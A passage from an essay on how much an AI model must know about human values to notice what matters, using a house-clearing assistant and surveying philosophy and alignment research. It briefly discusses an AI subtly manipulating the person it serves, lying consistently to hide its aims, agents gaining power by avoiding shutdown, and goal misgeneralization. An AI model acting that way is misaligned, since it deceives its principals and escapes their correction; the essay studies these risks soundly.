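But the dilemma leaves out the states between full knowledge and complete ignorance. In *The Possibility of Inquiry*, Gail Fine (2014) argues that Plato's own solution depends mainly on the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. A person can begin a search with true beliefs they can't justify. Likewise, the assistant could start from the belief that people often care about handwriting, which would lead it to ask about the letters. If it were convinced that the shoebox was rubbish, it would have no reason to look further. Meno was in that position before he met Socrates, since he thought his speeches were very good.

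In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi draws a different lesson from the dialogue. He says that to see a problem is already to sense a hidden connection among facts that nobody yet understands. If people could state everything they know, Meno's dilemma would have no answer. Since people do find and solve problems, they must know important things they cannot put into words.

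*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) supports this idea with an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they couldn't identify the syllables when asked. Polanyi compares this with knowing a person by signs we couldn't describe.

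Polanyi therefore accepts that a detector needs knowledge, but denies that anyone has to be able to write it down. This helps a designer who can't list what people care about. But the people in the experiment learned from the shocks, and an assistant would need some equivalent feedback, which it wouldn't get from the loss of a hair clip that nobody remembers.

Michael Bradie, in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974), argues that we can resolve Polanyi's version of the dilemma without appealing to tacit knowledge. One simple way is to distinguish a description from whatever fits it. The assistant can look for the person who wrote the letters without knowing that it was Ruth, and could recognize her by a signature. "Whatever the daughter would be sorry to lose" is also a description, but nothing on the objects shows which of them fit it. That leaves Meno's other question of how he would recognize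 what he was looking for.

People can find it hard to retrieve knowledge they already have. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025) observe that it is extremely hard to define our own concepts without leaving room for counterexamples. Thinking of a counterexample is moderately hard, and confirming one someone else supplies is trivial. Suppose someone defines a keepsake as something you keep because it belonged to a person you loved. You might need a minute to think of a counterexample, such as a pebble that belonged to nobody but came from a beach where the two of you once walked. If someone else mentions the pebble, you see at once that the definition is wrong.

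For an assistant, looking for what might matter is like thinking of the pebble. It is easier than listing everything the daughter values, which supports the claim that noticing is easier than solving. But it is harder than answering correctly when somebody else raises the question, so an assistant that knows what people care about may still not notice when those things are at stake.

### Rules that only raise a question

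The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to take a time bomb off a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room. As Tsu (2020) retells the story in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, the robot has rules about what is relevant, but the bomb goes off while it is still checking every feature of its surroundings against them. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones without examining them all. It adds a computational difficulty to the objection that a detector must already know what people care about, because even a detector with all the right concerns could run out of time.

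Tsu considers this a problem for AI but not for people. That difference is now smaller, because today's language models can answer a question about a long document without first listing its irrelevant facts, though they can still overlook a relevant one.

Barbara Herman, a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, thinks people use "rules of moral salience" to pick out what is relevant. Kant proposed testing the principle behind an action by asking whether everyone could act on it. But people can't run this test until they have noticed which features of the situation belong in the principle, such as the fact that what they are about to say is a lie. Herman's rules supply these features by marking things like lying, stealing or helping someone as morally salient, but they leave open what to do about them. A person could follow the rule about lying and still not know whether a particular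 lie was justified.

Herman's rules are therefore rules for detection. She holds that they can't be very complex, so they leave out exceptions. Tsu objects that causing pain isn't particularly salient when a nurse draws blood, nor is lying in a game of bluff, so the rules would sometimes lead people to see moral significance where there is none. In a detector, these mistakes would be false alarms, which do less harm than misses if there are few enough of them.

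Tsu also argues that no finite list of rules can be complete. The color of your shoelaces doesn't normally matter, but it does if you have promised your girlfriend that you'll wear yellow ones on a date. Herman could answer that the rule about promises covers this case, since anyone who takes promises seriously will pay attention to what they promised. Tsu replies that a tired person might accept the rule and still not notice the laces until his girlfriend reminds him.

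That is a good reason not to expect perfect detection, but the example also suggests that a detector might need only a few rules, because endlessly many features can matter for a limited number of reasons. The laces mattered because of a rule about promises and the fact that someone had made a promise about them. The hair clip matters because the daughter's mother wore it at her wedding, and an assistant that knew this would need only the general rule that people care about such things.

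Herman doesn't reject the objection's premises, because her rules take their content from Kant's moral principle that we must treat people as ends. But her account of the knowledge involved is modest. *Moral Literacy* (1997) compares moral competence to reading, a skill that nearly everyone can learn. It takes more than knowing facts, just as someone who can date the great operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi isn't musically literate. She adds that people can use the skill only "in a local idiom". An assistant might know that families keep what they treasure, but not that a particular family shows its affection for a mug by using it until it chips.

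### Seeing what a situation requires

John McDowell doubts that rules could do this. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of us, similar to a perceptual ability. He argues that this sensitivity doesn't come in separate parts. Suppose an action will upset one person, but the morally important fact is that another person has a right to it. Sparing the first person's feelings would be wrong, so someone who is truly kind must notice rights as well as feelings. Any two considerations can arise in the same situation, so nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all. If detection worked the same way, a detector would have to understand everything that matters before it could reliably notice anything.

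McDowell's account of salience seems to lead to the same conclusion. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She knew about both, and either could have moved her to act. She stayed with her friend because she saw the trouble as the salient fact, and McDowell thinks seeing it that way depends on her whole conception of how to live. Nobody could write that conception down as a set of rules, because any rules, however subtle, would sometimes seem wrong when applied mechanically.

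But the fact that McDowell calls salient is the one to act on. For a virtuous person, it silences competing considerations rather than outweighing them, so the party stops counting as a reason to leave. Anyone who sees the situation this way has already decided what to do. McDowell's account also includes a wider set of facts, all those that could engage one of the person's concerns, and her conception of how to live selects the salient one. A detector could report that wider set, both the party and the friend's trouble, and leave the choice to the principal. It would need to know the principal's concerns, but not which should prevail.

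McDowell's view also allows that a machine might learn. He notes that teachers show pupils what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and the pupils then manage new cases by themselves. No finite set of examples guarantees this. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who learns to add 2, reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, thinking they are still following the same rule. McDowell thinks people continue in the same way as each other because they share a human nature and a way of life. In the example of the daughter's three requests, the assistant's short list of sensible hypotheses guided how it generalized.

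Even if people can't write down how they recognize what is salient, a machine could still learn to recognize it from examples. According to Tsu, who defends a view like McDowell's, Paul Churchland explained this kind of perception by networks of neurons that respond to how closely a case resembles typical ones. Tsu also discusses an argument by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith that the cases a moral concept covers must share some pattern, since people manage to learn such concepts even though their minds are limited. On either account, a detector could work without a written list of concerns, but people's judgments would still have to shape its training.

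### The valet and the photograph albums

Asking a question can influence the person who answers. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an aging billionaire, wants to look at the family photograph albums before writing a will that divides his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to go through all the albums, so the valet could change who inherits by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be better to bring a representative selection, or to ask what the billionaire wants to judge by and choose pictures accordingly.

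Armstrong then makes the case harder by supposing that the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? The billionaire might also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be wrong about what he was like then. It is unclear which version of him the valet should obey. If he instead wants to give the money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, whatever the valet teaches him will shape his values.

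Armstrong points out that teaching an AI to avoid a list of improper methods of influence, such as lying and making threats, would be useless if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. He concludes that we have to judge influence by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ideally should. An AI that could make this comparison would have done "almost all the work of establishing human values", even if it only had to identify a range of acceptable outcomes. Better questions wouldn't solve this problem, because the way the AI asks a question could determine the answer.

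Paul Christiano replied that we can also judge what the AI is trying to do. He wouldn't want an AI to choose its actions so as to make him value something without his knowledge, even if the conversation were pleasant. If he asks the AI what it is trying to achieve and it says that it wants him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. It might lie, but staying consistent under further questions would require an elaborate set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Christiano thus denies the objection's third premise, since we can recognize influence as improper by its aim, and doing so takes little knowledge of what the person values.

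Armstrong thought this was an improvement, but noted how easy it is to mislead someone with truthful answers. The valet could honestly say that he was trying to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Another participant described an AI that is entirely honest but has a skewed understanding of moral philosophy. It explains the arguments for a mistaken view so clearly that its user accepts them, and no question about its aims would reveal anything wrong. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He wants an AI that tries to help people in the way they want, and he doesn't expect it to prevent every moral error.

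Christiano's test is better suited to detecting deliberate manipulation than unintended influence. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth's letters to the daughter a minute after the daughter has found her parents' wedding photograph. She might answer differently than she would have an hour earlier, even though the assistant wasn't trying to influence her.

But the valet can see that his choice of photographs might matter without knowing who should inherit. He needs to know that a busy man will look at whatever is on top, and that a will is important to the person writing it. Armstrong's hard cases begin after that, when the valet has to decide which selection would be fair. They make solving the problem look very difficult and noticing it fairly easy. The valet could warn his employer that the order of the photographs may sway him, and ask how he would like them arranged. Asking wouldn't completely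 remove the problem, because the question might sway him too.

### A detector that always knows when to stop

A more abstract argument, from research on ontology identification, is that a perfectly cautious detector would have to know nearly everything about human values. Ontology identification means finding where an AI model's internal calculations correspond to a concept people use.

Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will record, and people want to know whether a diamond is still inside. Cameras can mislead, so people train a second program, called a reporter, to work out the answer from the model's internal calculations. They can train it only on easy cases, where they know the answer for certain. The reporter has to meet two conditions:

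- It never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- It answers yes to at least one case outside the easy ones.

The assistant would meet similar conditions if "yes" meant that it could safely go ahead without asking. It would never go ahead when something mattered, but it would sometimes go ahead in a situation that the daughter hadn't already settled. The argument then runs as follows:

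1. The reporter says yes to at least one new case, and the first condition guarantees that it is right.
2. People add that case to the labeled ones and use the larger set to train a new model and a new reporter.
3. The new reporter meets both conditions too, so it correctly says yes to at least one further case.
4. By repeating this, people eventually obtain a collection of reporters that judges every case correctly.

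Such a judge would be right even in situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts. The argument's proponents believe that people make these revisions according to their goals. One of them describes a paragliding event that distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. When a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license, the organizers could reasonably have classified the newcomer in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A perfect judge would therefore have to understand people's purposes, but it is hard to see how it could have learned them from only factual questions, such as whether a diamond was in a vault. The proponents conclude that no such judge is possible, although they describe this last part of the argument as informal.

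The third step is the weak one. Suppose 100 cases are ordered by strangeness, and people can label the first ten. Each new reporter extends the range by five until case 40, after which every reporter answers no to all further cases. No reporter has wrongly answered yes, and together they have gone well beyond the easy cases, but the process has stopped. The argument rules this out by assuming that people can always find a model and a reporter that go further. One critic observed that this assumption becomes stronger as the range of cases grows. If the range includes cases where the question no longer has a clear meaning, we already have good reason to doubt it.

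Continual progress might not be enough either. Suppose there are infinitely many cases, the first round settles 10% of them, and each later round settles half as many as the one before. The total will never exceed 20%. The proponents acknowledge they haven't proved that the process reaches its end.

The argument also depends on the reporter never making a dangerous mistake. If each round has a 99.9% chance of adding only correct labels, the chance of a thousand rounds without a mistake is about 37%. Later reporters will learn from any mistake, so a reporter that misses a few things wouldn't become a perfect judge by training on its own answers. The proponents suspect that a considerably weaker guarantee would be enough, but they haven't shown this.

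Some critics thought that a system might learn from the easy cases when to stop. Any set of labeled cases may belong to a larger set that clearly doesn't go too far beyond them, including everything that follows logically from them. The system could answer within that larger set and ask about the rest. On this view, knowing when to stop doesn't take much knowledge of values beyond what the easy cases contain.

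The proponents responded with an example in which robotic surgery turns someone's pet dog into an exact mirror image of itself. The dog seems healthy, but its molecules now have the opposite handedness to those of every other living thing, so it can't live on any food on Earth and starves. Moving or rotating the dog would have done no harm, and nobody would mind if a diamond became its own mirror image. They argued that a system couldn't know which of these changes was dangerous unless it knew what people value about dogs and diamonds.

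A detector, however, can flag both the mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond without telling them apart, though this leads to one unnecessary question. The easy cases would also provide a basis for treating mirroring differently from movement, since they would include many dogs that had moved or turned around but none that had become mirror images. The harder problem is that every case is new in some way. Each walk takes place on a date that no earlier example contains, so a detector that flagged every novelty would flag every walk. It needs some way to tell which novelties matter, just as the out-of-distribution detectors needed a known distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The salience objection applies to that choice as well.

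Another critic suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". A system that plans ahead could then avoid ambiguous situations and choose actions that leave the diamond unmistakably safe. It wouldn't have to decide what people would say about a diamond taken apart and reassembled, because it would never take one apart.

### A cat between the robot and the wall

Armstrong wants an AI to ask people about an issue when it is important to them, and to phrase its questions so that the answers reflect what they really prefer. For example, "Shall I move six centimeters to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vital if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. This is much easier for an AI that already knows people's preferences, and Armstrong doubts that an AI could do it otherwise.

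Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, is more optimistic. He thinks an AI with good motives could describe the options and their consequences clearly and let people choose. If their answer would depend on the wording of the question, the AI could first ask them how they want to be asked.

A critic of Armstrong's view pointed out that a woman called Alice could help Bob in this way without knowing what he would want on reflection. Armstrong replied that Alice couldn't do the same for a sufficiently alien being, because she would project human assumptions onto its behavior. The critic thought that she could first learn how the alien thinks, and be very cautious until she had. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very unusual values, such as regarding the saying of a certain word as the worst thing that could happen. This exception shows that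 Alice can avoid terrible mistakes only if she has some idea of what kinds of action might be terrible, and it wouldn't occur to her that saying a word could be one of them.

Armstrong and Shah nevertheless agree that an AI doesn't have to know all of human values. It needs enough "structural assumptions" to work out particular values when it needs them. On this view, the objection is right that a detector must represent something about people's concerns, but the detector doesn't have to represent them all in advance. They disagree about which assumptions would be enough. Shah thinks a well-defined way of asking for feedback might be, while Armstrong thinks feedback works best when the AI is already well aligned with people. But Armstrong also suggests that feedback and alignment could develop together, since some knowledge of values would help the AI ask better questions, and the answers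 would add to its knowledge.

Three assumptions of this kind might be that living creatures matter, that people mind losing what they can't replace, and that an object can matter because of the person it came from. None is specifically about a cat, a letter or a hair clip. The first would be enough for the robot to ask before moving, and the other two would lead the assistant to ask about the letters. The assistant would also have to look at the wedding photograph to ask about the hair clip.

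## How much must a detector know about human values?

An assistant that knew only a few general things about people, such as that they mind losing what they can't replace, would ask about the letters. Whether that is enough depends on what the detector has to report. A kitchen drawer might hold forty things, including the tin opener that the dead man took on every camping holiday. A detector could report that something in the drawer matters to the daughter, that the tin opener matters to her, or how much she would mind losing it.

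Detecting that something in the house matters takes the least knowledge. Like a positive result from higher criticism, which shows that some signals are present without identifying them, this is of little use here until the assistant has narrowed it down to one thing, or at least to one drawer. The assistant also needs a rough idea of how much the thing matters, because a question is worth asking only if the expected loss from not asking outweighs the trouble of asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) ranks questions in this way for software engineering, favoring the one whose answer would most improve the finished work among those the user can answer. House clearing has no equivalent of the tests programmers can run on finished software.

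An assistant that has noticed an important choice may still ask about it badly. In an experiment from *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026), language models could report up to three ambiguities in a task on each run. Over 60 runs, they made 172 of the 180 possible reports. In some reports, the models identified a relevant choice but asked an unclear question, or asked about something the task description had already settled.

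### A perfect detector would know much of the answer

Suppose the assistant could leave the letters in the shoebox for the daughter, put them in a folder for her, give them to her aunt, or burn them. A perfect detector compares each of the six pairs of options and detects a difference that matters to her in every pair except the shoebox and the folder. The options therefore form three groups, and she is indifferent only between options in the same group. The detector doesn't show how she ranks the groups, but there are only six possible rankings. Picking out the right one takes about 2.6 bits of information, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

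Four options can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed. If all 75 were equally likely, specifying the full ranking would take 6.2 bits, and the detector would have supplied 3.6 of them, more than half.

The detector's share of the information about a person's values is larger when most differences don't matter to her. Suppose the assistant must either keep or discard each of the 1,200 things in the house, and the daughter cares about 12 of them. Identifying those 12 takes about 94 bits, and specifying whether she wants each one kept or discarded takes only 12 more. The share is smaller when there are many options and she cares about every difference. With ten options and no ties, the detector flags all 45 pairs, which leaves 3.6 million possible orders, and identifying hers takes about 22 bits.

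A detector that also reports how much each difference matters nearly settles how the options rank. Suppose it puts the difference between keeping the letters in the folder and giving them to the aunt at 20, between giving them to the aunt and burning them at 30, and between keeping them and burning them at 50. Since 20 and 30 add up to 50, giving the letters to the aunt must rank between the other two if the daughter's preferences lie on a single scale. Only two orders remain, and the assistant can choose between them by asking whether she would rather keep the letters or burn them.

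Making the detector less sensitive doesn't avoid this. If it reports only differences above 40, the only pair it flags is the folder and burning. That again puts the aunt in the middle, which leaves two possible orders, compared with six for the more sensitive detector.

A detector that needs little knowledge of the daughter must therefore be coarse in another way, by not comparing the possible outcomes at all.

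### Two models that point opposite ways

Even a coarse detector needs information about which features of a thing matter. Suppose 1,000 features, such as handwriting, age and price, could matter to the daughter, and 20 of them do. There are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 features from 1,000, so naming the right 20 takes about 138 bits.

Resolving a question also requires knowing how the 20 features matter. Suppose each feature has a weight, and each pair of features has another weight for how the two interact. For example, handwriting might matter more when the writer is dead. If each weight takes 8 bits to write down, the 20 single weights and 190 pair weights take 210 × 8 = 1,680 bits. On this model, a detector needs about a twelfth as much information as the weights contain.

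A second model gives the opposite result. The daughter rates a series of situations, and each rating is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, worked out how many such ratings it takes to find which weights are not zero. If k of p features matter, the number is typically on the order of k log(p/k). For 20 of 1,000 features that is about 113 ratings, using base-2 logarithms, though the result leaves the constant factor open. Someone who already knew the 20 features could work out their weights from 20 noiseless ratings, because 20 independent equations determine 20 unknowns. So here finding the features takes several times as much data as finding the weights.

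| Assumption | Which 20 features matter | How they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Written description, only the direction of each effect | 138 bits | 20 bits |
| Written description, 8-bit weights | 138 bits | 160 bits |
| Written description, 8-bit weights and interactions | 138 bits | 1,680 bits |
| Ratings, no interactions | About 113 ratings | 20 ratings |

The results differ mainly because of interactions between features. Without interactions, even the written description needs nearly as many bits to list the features as to give their weights, and the list needs more bits than the weights if only the direction of each effect is needed. With interactions, someone who knew the 20 features would need 210 exact ratings instead of 20. Knowing what matters is therefore most of knowing what to do if the things people care about add up, but only a small part if they combine in complicated ways.

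How much the assistant must learn from each family also depends on whether people share the list. If nearly everyone cares about the same 20 features, a developer can learn them once from many people and build them into the assistant. If each family has its own list, the assistant has to learn it from the daughter, which would take at least 138 yes-or-no questions.

Wainwright's result also depends on favorable data. It assumes that all the features vary at random from one observation to the next, which they don't in real life, and no number of ratings can reveal the importance of a feature that never changes. Smaller weights also require more ratings. Once the smallest weight is low enough to determine the number of ratings that Wainwright proves sufficient, halving that weight quadruples the number.

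### When the same feature matters only sometimes

Both models assume a fixed list of features, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favor of an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. Having borrowed a book from someone is usually a reason to return it, but not if they stole it from a library. In the house, handwriting matters on a letter from Ruth but not on a note of the gas meter reading. A chip makes most mugs less worth keeping, but the chip on the father's mug is a reason to keep it, because it comes from the mornings he used it.

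If the relevance of every feature can depend on all the others, the detector needs a table of every combination of features instead of a list. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2^20 combinations, so recording whether the thing matters in each one would take about a million bits, compared with 138 for the list. The table presumably has some pattern, since people learn it, but the pattern may be much harder to write down than a list of 20 features.

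A detector can work with less information than a resolver about when a feature matters, up to a point. Because handwriting sometimes matters, the detector can flag all of it, even if that leads to a few pointless questions about handwritten meter readings. A resolver has to determine whether the handwriting matters in each case. But if almost any feature can matter in some situation, a detector that lists every such feature will flag everything in the house. To ask fewer questions, it also needs some information about when each feature matters.

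Researchers have built several detectors that try to avoid writing down such a list.

### Asking where hypotheses disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells an old machine learning fable about a neural network that the US Army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well that the researchers grew suspicious. All the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues of a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier distinguished types of bug by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

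Taylor and colleagues want a system that would notice that it had seen no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and would ask a person about such cases. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. One approach is to keep every hypothesis that fits the examples and look for cases where the hypotheses give different labels. "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" give the same labels for all the training pictures but different labels for an American tank in sunshine, so the system asks a person to label such a picture. This doesn't require knowing which hypothesis is right or why people care about tanks.

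This is different from asking about borderline cases. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a system that has learned to identify tanks by brightness and asks the user about random patterns of medium brightness to find the exact cutoff. The user doesn't know why it is asking and answers "not a tank" each time. The system concludes that only very bright pictures count as tanks, so its questions have made it more precise about the wrong concept.

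The system can detect the ambiguity only if it has both hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues point out that a Bayesian classifier would become uncertain about the right pictures if it had a variable for whether light levels were relevant, but that choosing the right variables is hard in practice. The assistant would need an equivalent variable for whether it matters who wrote a letter. Either someone has to include that variable or the assistant has to construct it from what it has learned about people.

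A commenter on the Arbital page thought that a fairly sophisticated system could predict what a person would say if shown two ways of classifying a picture. The difficulty would then be getting it to act on that prediction. Someone replied that this doesn't help a system that is still learning, by the same kind of induction, what a user is or what a user wants. Answers to easier questions can help with harder ones, but the first answers have to be reliable.

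*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training that fits two substantially different goals equally well may produce a system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

### Training models to disagree

Training several networks separately doesn't reliably produce useful disagreement, because they all tend to learn the simplest pattern. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore trained a single network to make conflicting predictions. In one test, the labeled pictures showed waterbirds only against water and landbirds only against land, so a network could get every label right by looking at the background. The researchers also supplied unlabeled pictures that included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

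Their network had two outputs, which they call heads. The researchers trained both heads to label the first set of pictures correctly, while making their predictions on the unlabeled pictures as statistically independent as possible. Requiring opposite answers would not have worked, because a head that always contradicts the other still relies on the same feature. The researchers then obtained labels for 16 of the pictures on which the heads disagreed most, and kept the head that did better on them.

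This method was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. It also did better with four labels for the new pictures than two other methods did with 128.

Somebody chose unlabeled pictures in which the birds didn't always match the backgrounds, although nobody told the network that birds matter and backgrounds don't. Lee and colleagues note that choosing these pictures can also give the network information about which differences people care about most. If the assistant's unlabeled examples contained letters only from relatives, no head could reveal a disagreement about Ruth. Two heads were also enough for this test because it had two obvious explanations. The house example has thousands of explanations, and most disagreements between them would be about details like the thickness of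 the paper.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022), published at about the same time, also trains a set of models to find different solutions, so that one of them is likely to be close to the right one. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of unlabeled pictures. This saves the work of collecting them, but people can no longer use those pictures to indicate which differences they care about.

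*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a related idea to systems that learn by trial and error. The method trains them on the situations where they fall furthest short of the best possible score, which tend to be those where the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behavior. The designers don't need to know the substitute goal or find those situations themselves. But they do need a reliable reward for the intended goal in those situations, so someone must already have resolved the ambiguity that the method finds.

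A system might try to save the user's time by imagining answers to its questions instead of asking them. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested this on questions that were ambiguous or had information removed. Averaging over several imagined clarifications recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the paper concludes that a system should detect what is missing and then ask the user. Similarly, an assistant that has detected that its hypotheses conflict over Ruth's letters can't resolve the conflict by imagining the daughter's reply.

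### Noticing that a correction makes no sense

All these methods look for the right hypothesis among those the system already has. A system can also notice that none of its hypotheses fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. The robot has a short list of features the person might care about, such as the cup's height above the table. If the person cares about something not on the list, such as keeping the cup upright, an ordinary learning robot misreads the push as a preference about height.

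Their robot compares the person's push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its confidence that it understands the push is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joints it controls, λ is a constant and ‖u‖² measures the effort of the push. Suppose λ is 1, the arm has seven joints and the smallest sufficient push takes an effort of 4. If the person pushes almost straight down, with an effort of 4.5, the confidence is 7. If they push mostly sideways, with an effort of 18, it is 0.25. A person who wanted only to lower the cup would hardly have chosen such an inefficient way of doing it, so the robot learns little from the push.

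In a study with 12 people, when participants corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired path than one that treated every push as reliable. The two did about equally well when the model included the feature. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning in the robot that estimated its confidence.

The method needs a list of known features and, for calibration, some pushes from people whom the researchers had told what to correct. It doesn't need to know what the person cares about, because the person's reaction shows that something is missing from the list. Suppose the assistant knows about price, age and handwriting, and the daughter takes the chipped mug off the pile marked "to go". None of these features explains her choice, so the assistant can stop and ask before it throws out anything else from the kitchen.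 But she can't react to the hair clip if she never sees it.

A coincidence can also hide the problem. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the robot's list. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was on the list, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop.

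Bobu and colleagues consider a related problem fundamental. The more hypotheses a system has, the more likely it is that one of them will fit any particular correction. A language model could generate a dozen reasons why the daughter took the mug, such as needing one for her coffee or liking blue. The assistant would need many varied corrections before it could conclude that none of its explanations was right, while a robot with only three features would need fewer.

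*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, left open how the robot could identify the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) adds a second step. When the robot's confidence falls below a threshold, it stops adjusting its old features and learns a new one from the person.

### Neglect or indifference?

People also leave things out when they show a robot what to do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

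The robot measures how much each feature varies and compares this with simulations in which a demonstrator does or doesn't attend to that feature. If a feature varies a lot, the robot may ask about it. For example, it might say that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and ask for more demonstrations with that in mind.

The hidden knowledge of values is in an earlier step. An apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker also lay on the simulated table, and the robot's distance from each varied. To avoid asking about them, Merker and colleagues first had a language model judge which features "a typical human would consider necessary" for the task, with instructions to exclude any feature whose importance was unclear. That works for a fork, but a similar filter would drop the hair clip before the assistant had looked at the evidence.

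In simulation, these questions usually taught the robot what mattered with fewer extra demonstrations than questions about random features did. Merker and colleagues then tested them with a real robot and 12 people. The robot's performance improved slightly after it named the feature it was unsure about, and worsened slightly when it only asked for more demonstrations or first showed what it planned to do. Much of the benefit came from giving the new demonstrations extra weight for the named feature. The differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions. The researchers had also told participants which four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one, so the study tested whether the question helped but not whether the robot could find the right feature to ask about.

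People who watched the robot's planned movement often misidentified which of the four features it had misunderstood, although they knew all four. Noticing that a plan was wrong therefore didn't reliably tell them what the robot had got wrong.

### Asking before doing what can't be undone

An assistant could avoid modeling the daughter's values by asking before it does anything irreversible. To follow this rule, it needs a model of what its actions do and which ones it can reverse. It would have to ask before burning the letters, but could move a box from one room to another without asking.

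But throwing away an old newspaper is as irreversible as throwing away a letter, so in the house the rule would flag nearly everything that goes into the lorry. It would also miss some reversible actions that people object to. If the assistant wears the dead man's coat while it works and then hangs it back on its hook, nothing has changed, but the daughter may mind very much. No action is reversible in every detail, so someone also has to decide which differences to ignore, such as a book going back on the shelf a centimeter to the left.

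Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a more general measure called attainable utility preservation. They give an agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The idea is that abilities overlap. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, including ones the designers forgot to mention. The agent's adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s is

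R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, nothing),

where R is the reward for its actual task, Q_i is how well it could pursue extra goal i after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an agent's ability to pursue three extra goals would be 10, 8 and 2 if it did nothing, and 10, 4 and 3 after some action. The sizes of the changes add up to 5, a quarter of the original total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.17, so an action with a reward of 1 is worth 0.83 after the penalty. The increase from 2 to 3 also counts, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

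Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grid puzzles. In one, the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it, and in another it runs into a person. An ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of the five. Relative reachability, an older method that penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach, failed two. The full version of the new method, which used random extra goals, passed all five. In a simpler version, as few as five such goals were enough. The researchers attribute the new method's advantage to better design choices, and expect that relative reachability would also pass with the same choices.

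These agents avoided side effects without being given a list of them. But the grids contained only a crate or a person, so the designers had already left out everything that doesn't matter. The designers also chose the baseline against which the agent's actions were compared. When the baseline was the starting situation instead of doing nothing, the agent interfered with a moving pallet it should have left alone. They also chose the penalty weight, λ. If it was above 1, the penalty for finishing the task exceeded the reward, so the agent never finished.

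If the assistant used this penalty with random goals to decide when to ask, it would ask before risking things that are useful for many purposes. These would include the house keys and the van, since almost every plan depends on them. The hair clip matters for only one purpose, which a random set of goals is unlikely to include. The designers could add goals closer to the daughter's, such as keeping whatever reminds her of her mother, but then they would be supplying the knowledge of values that the method was meant to do without.

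*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts λ after each outcome. This adjustment requires someone or something to recognize a bad outcome.

Irreversibility is more useful as a warning sign where most actions can be undone. The assistant has forty errands and can reverse most of them, for example by renewing a magazine subscription or borrowing a library book again. Perhaps six would destroy something for good, and one of those is cancelling a dead man's phone contract, which deletes his voicemail greeting. An assistant that asked before each of the six would bring up the greeting without knowing that anyone cares about his voice. It would only have to know that the phone company deletes the recording.

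## Do people notice moral problems more easily than they resolve them?

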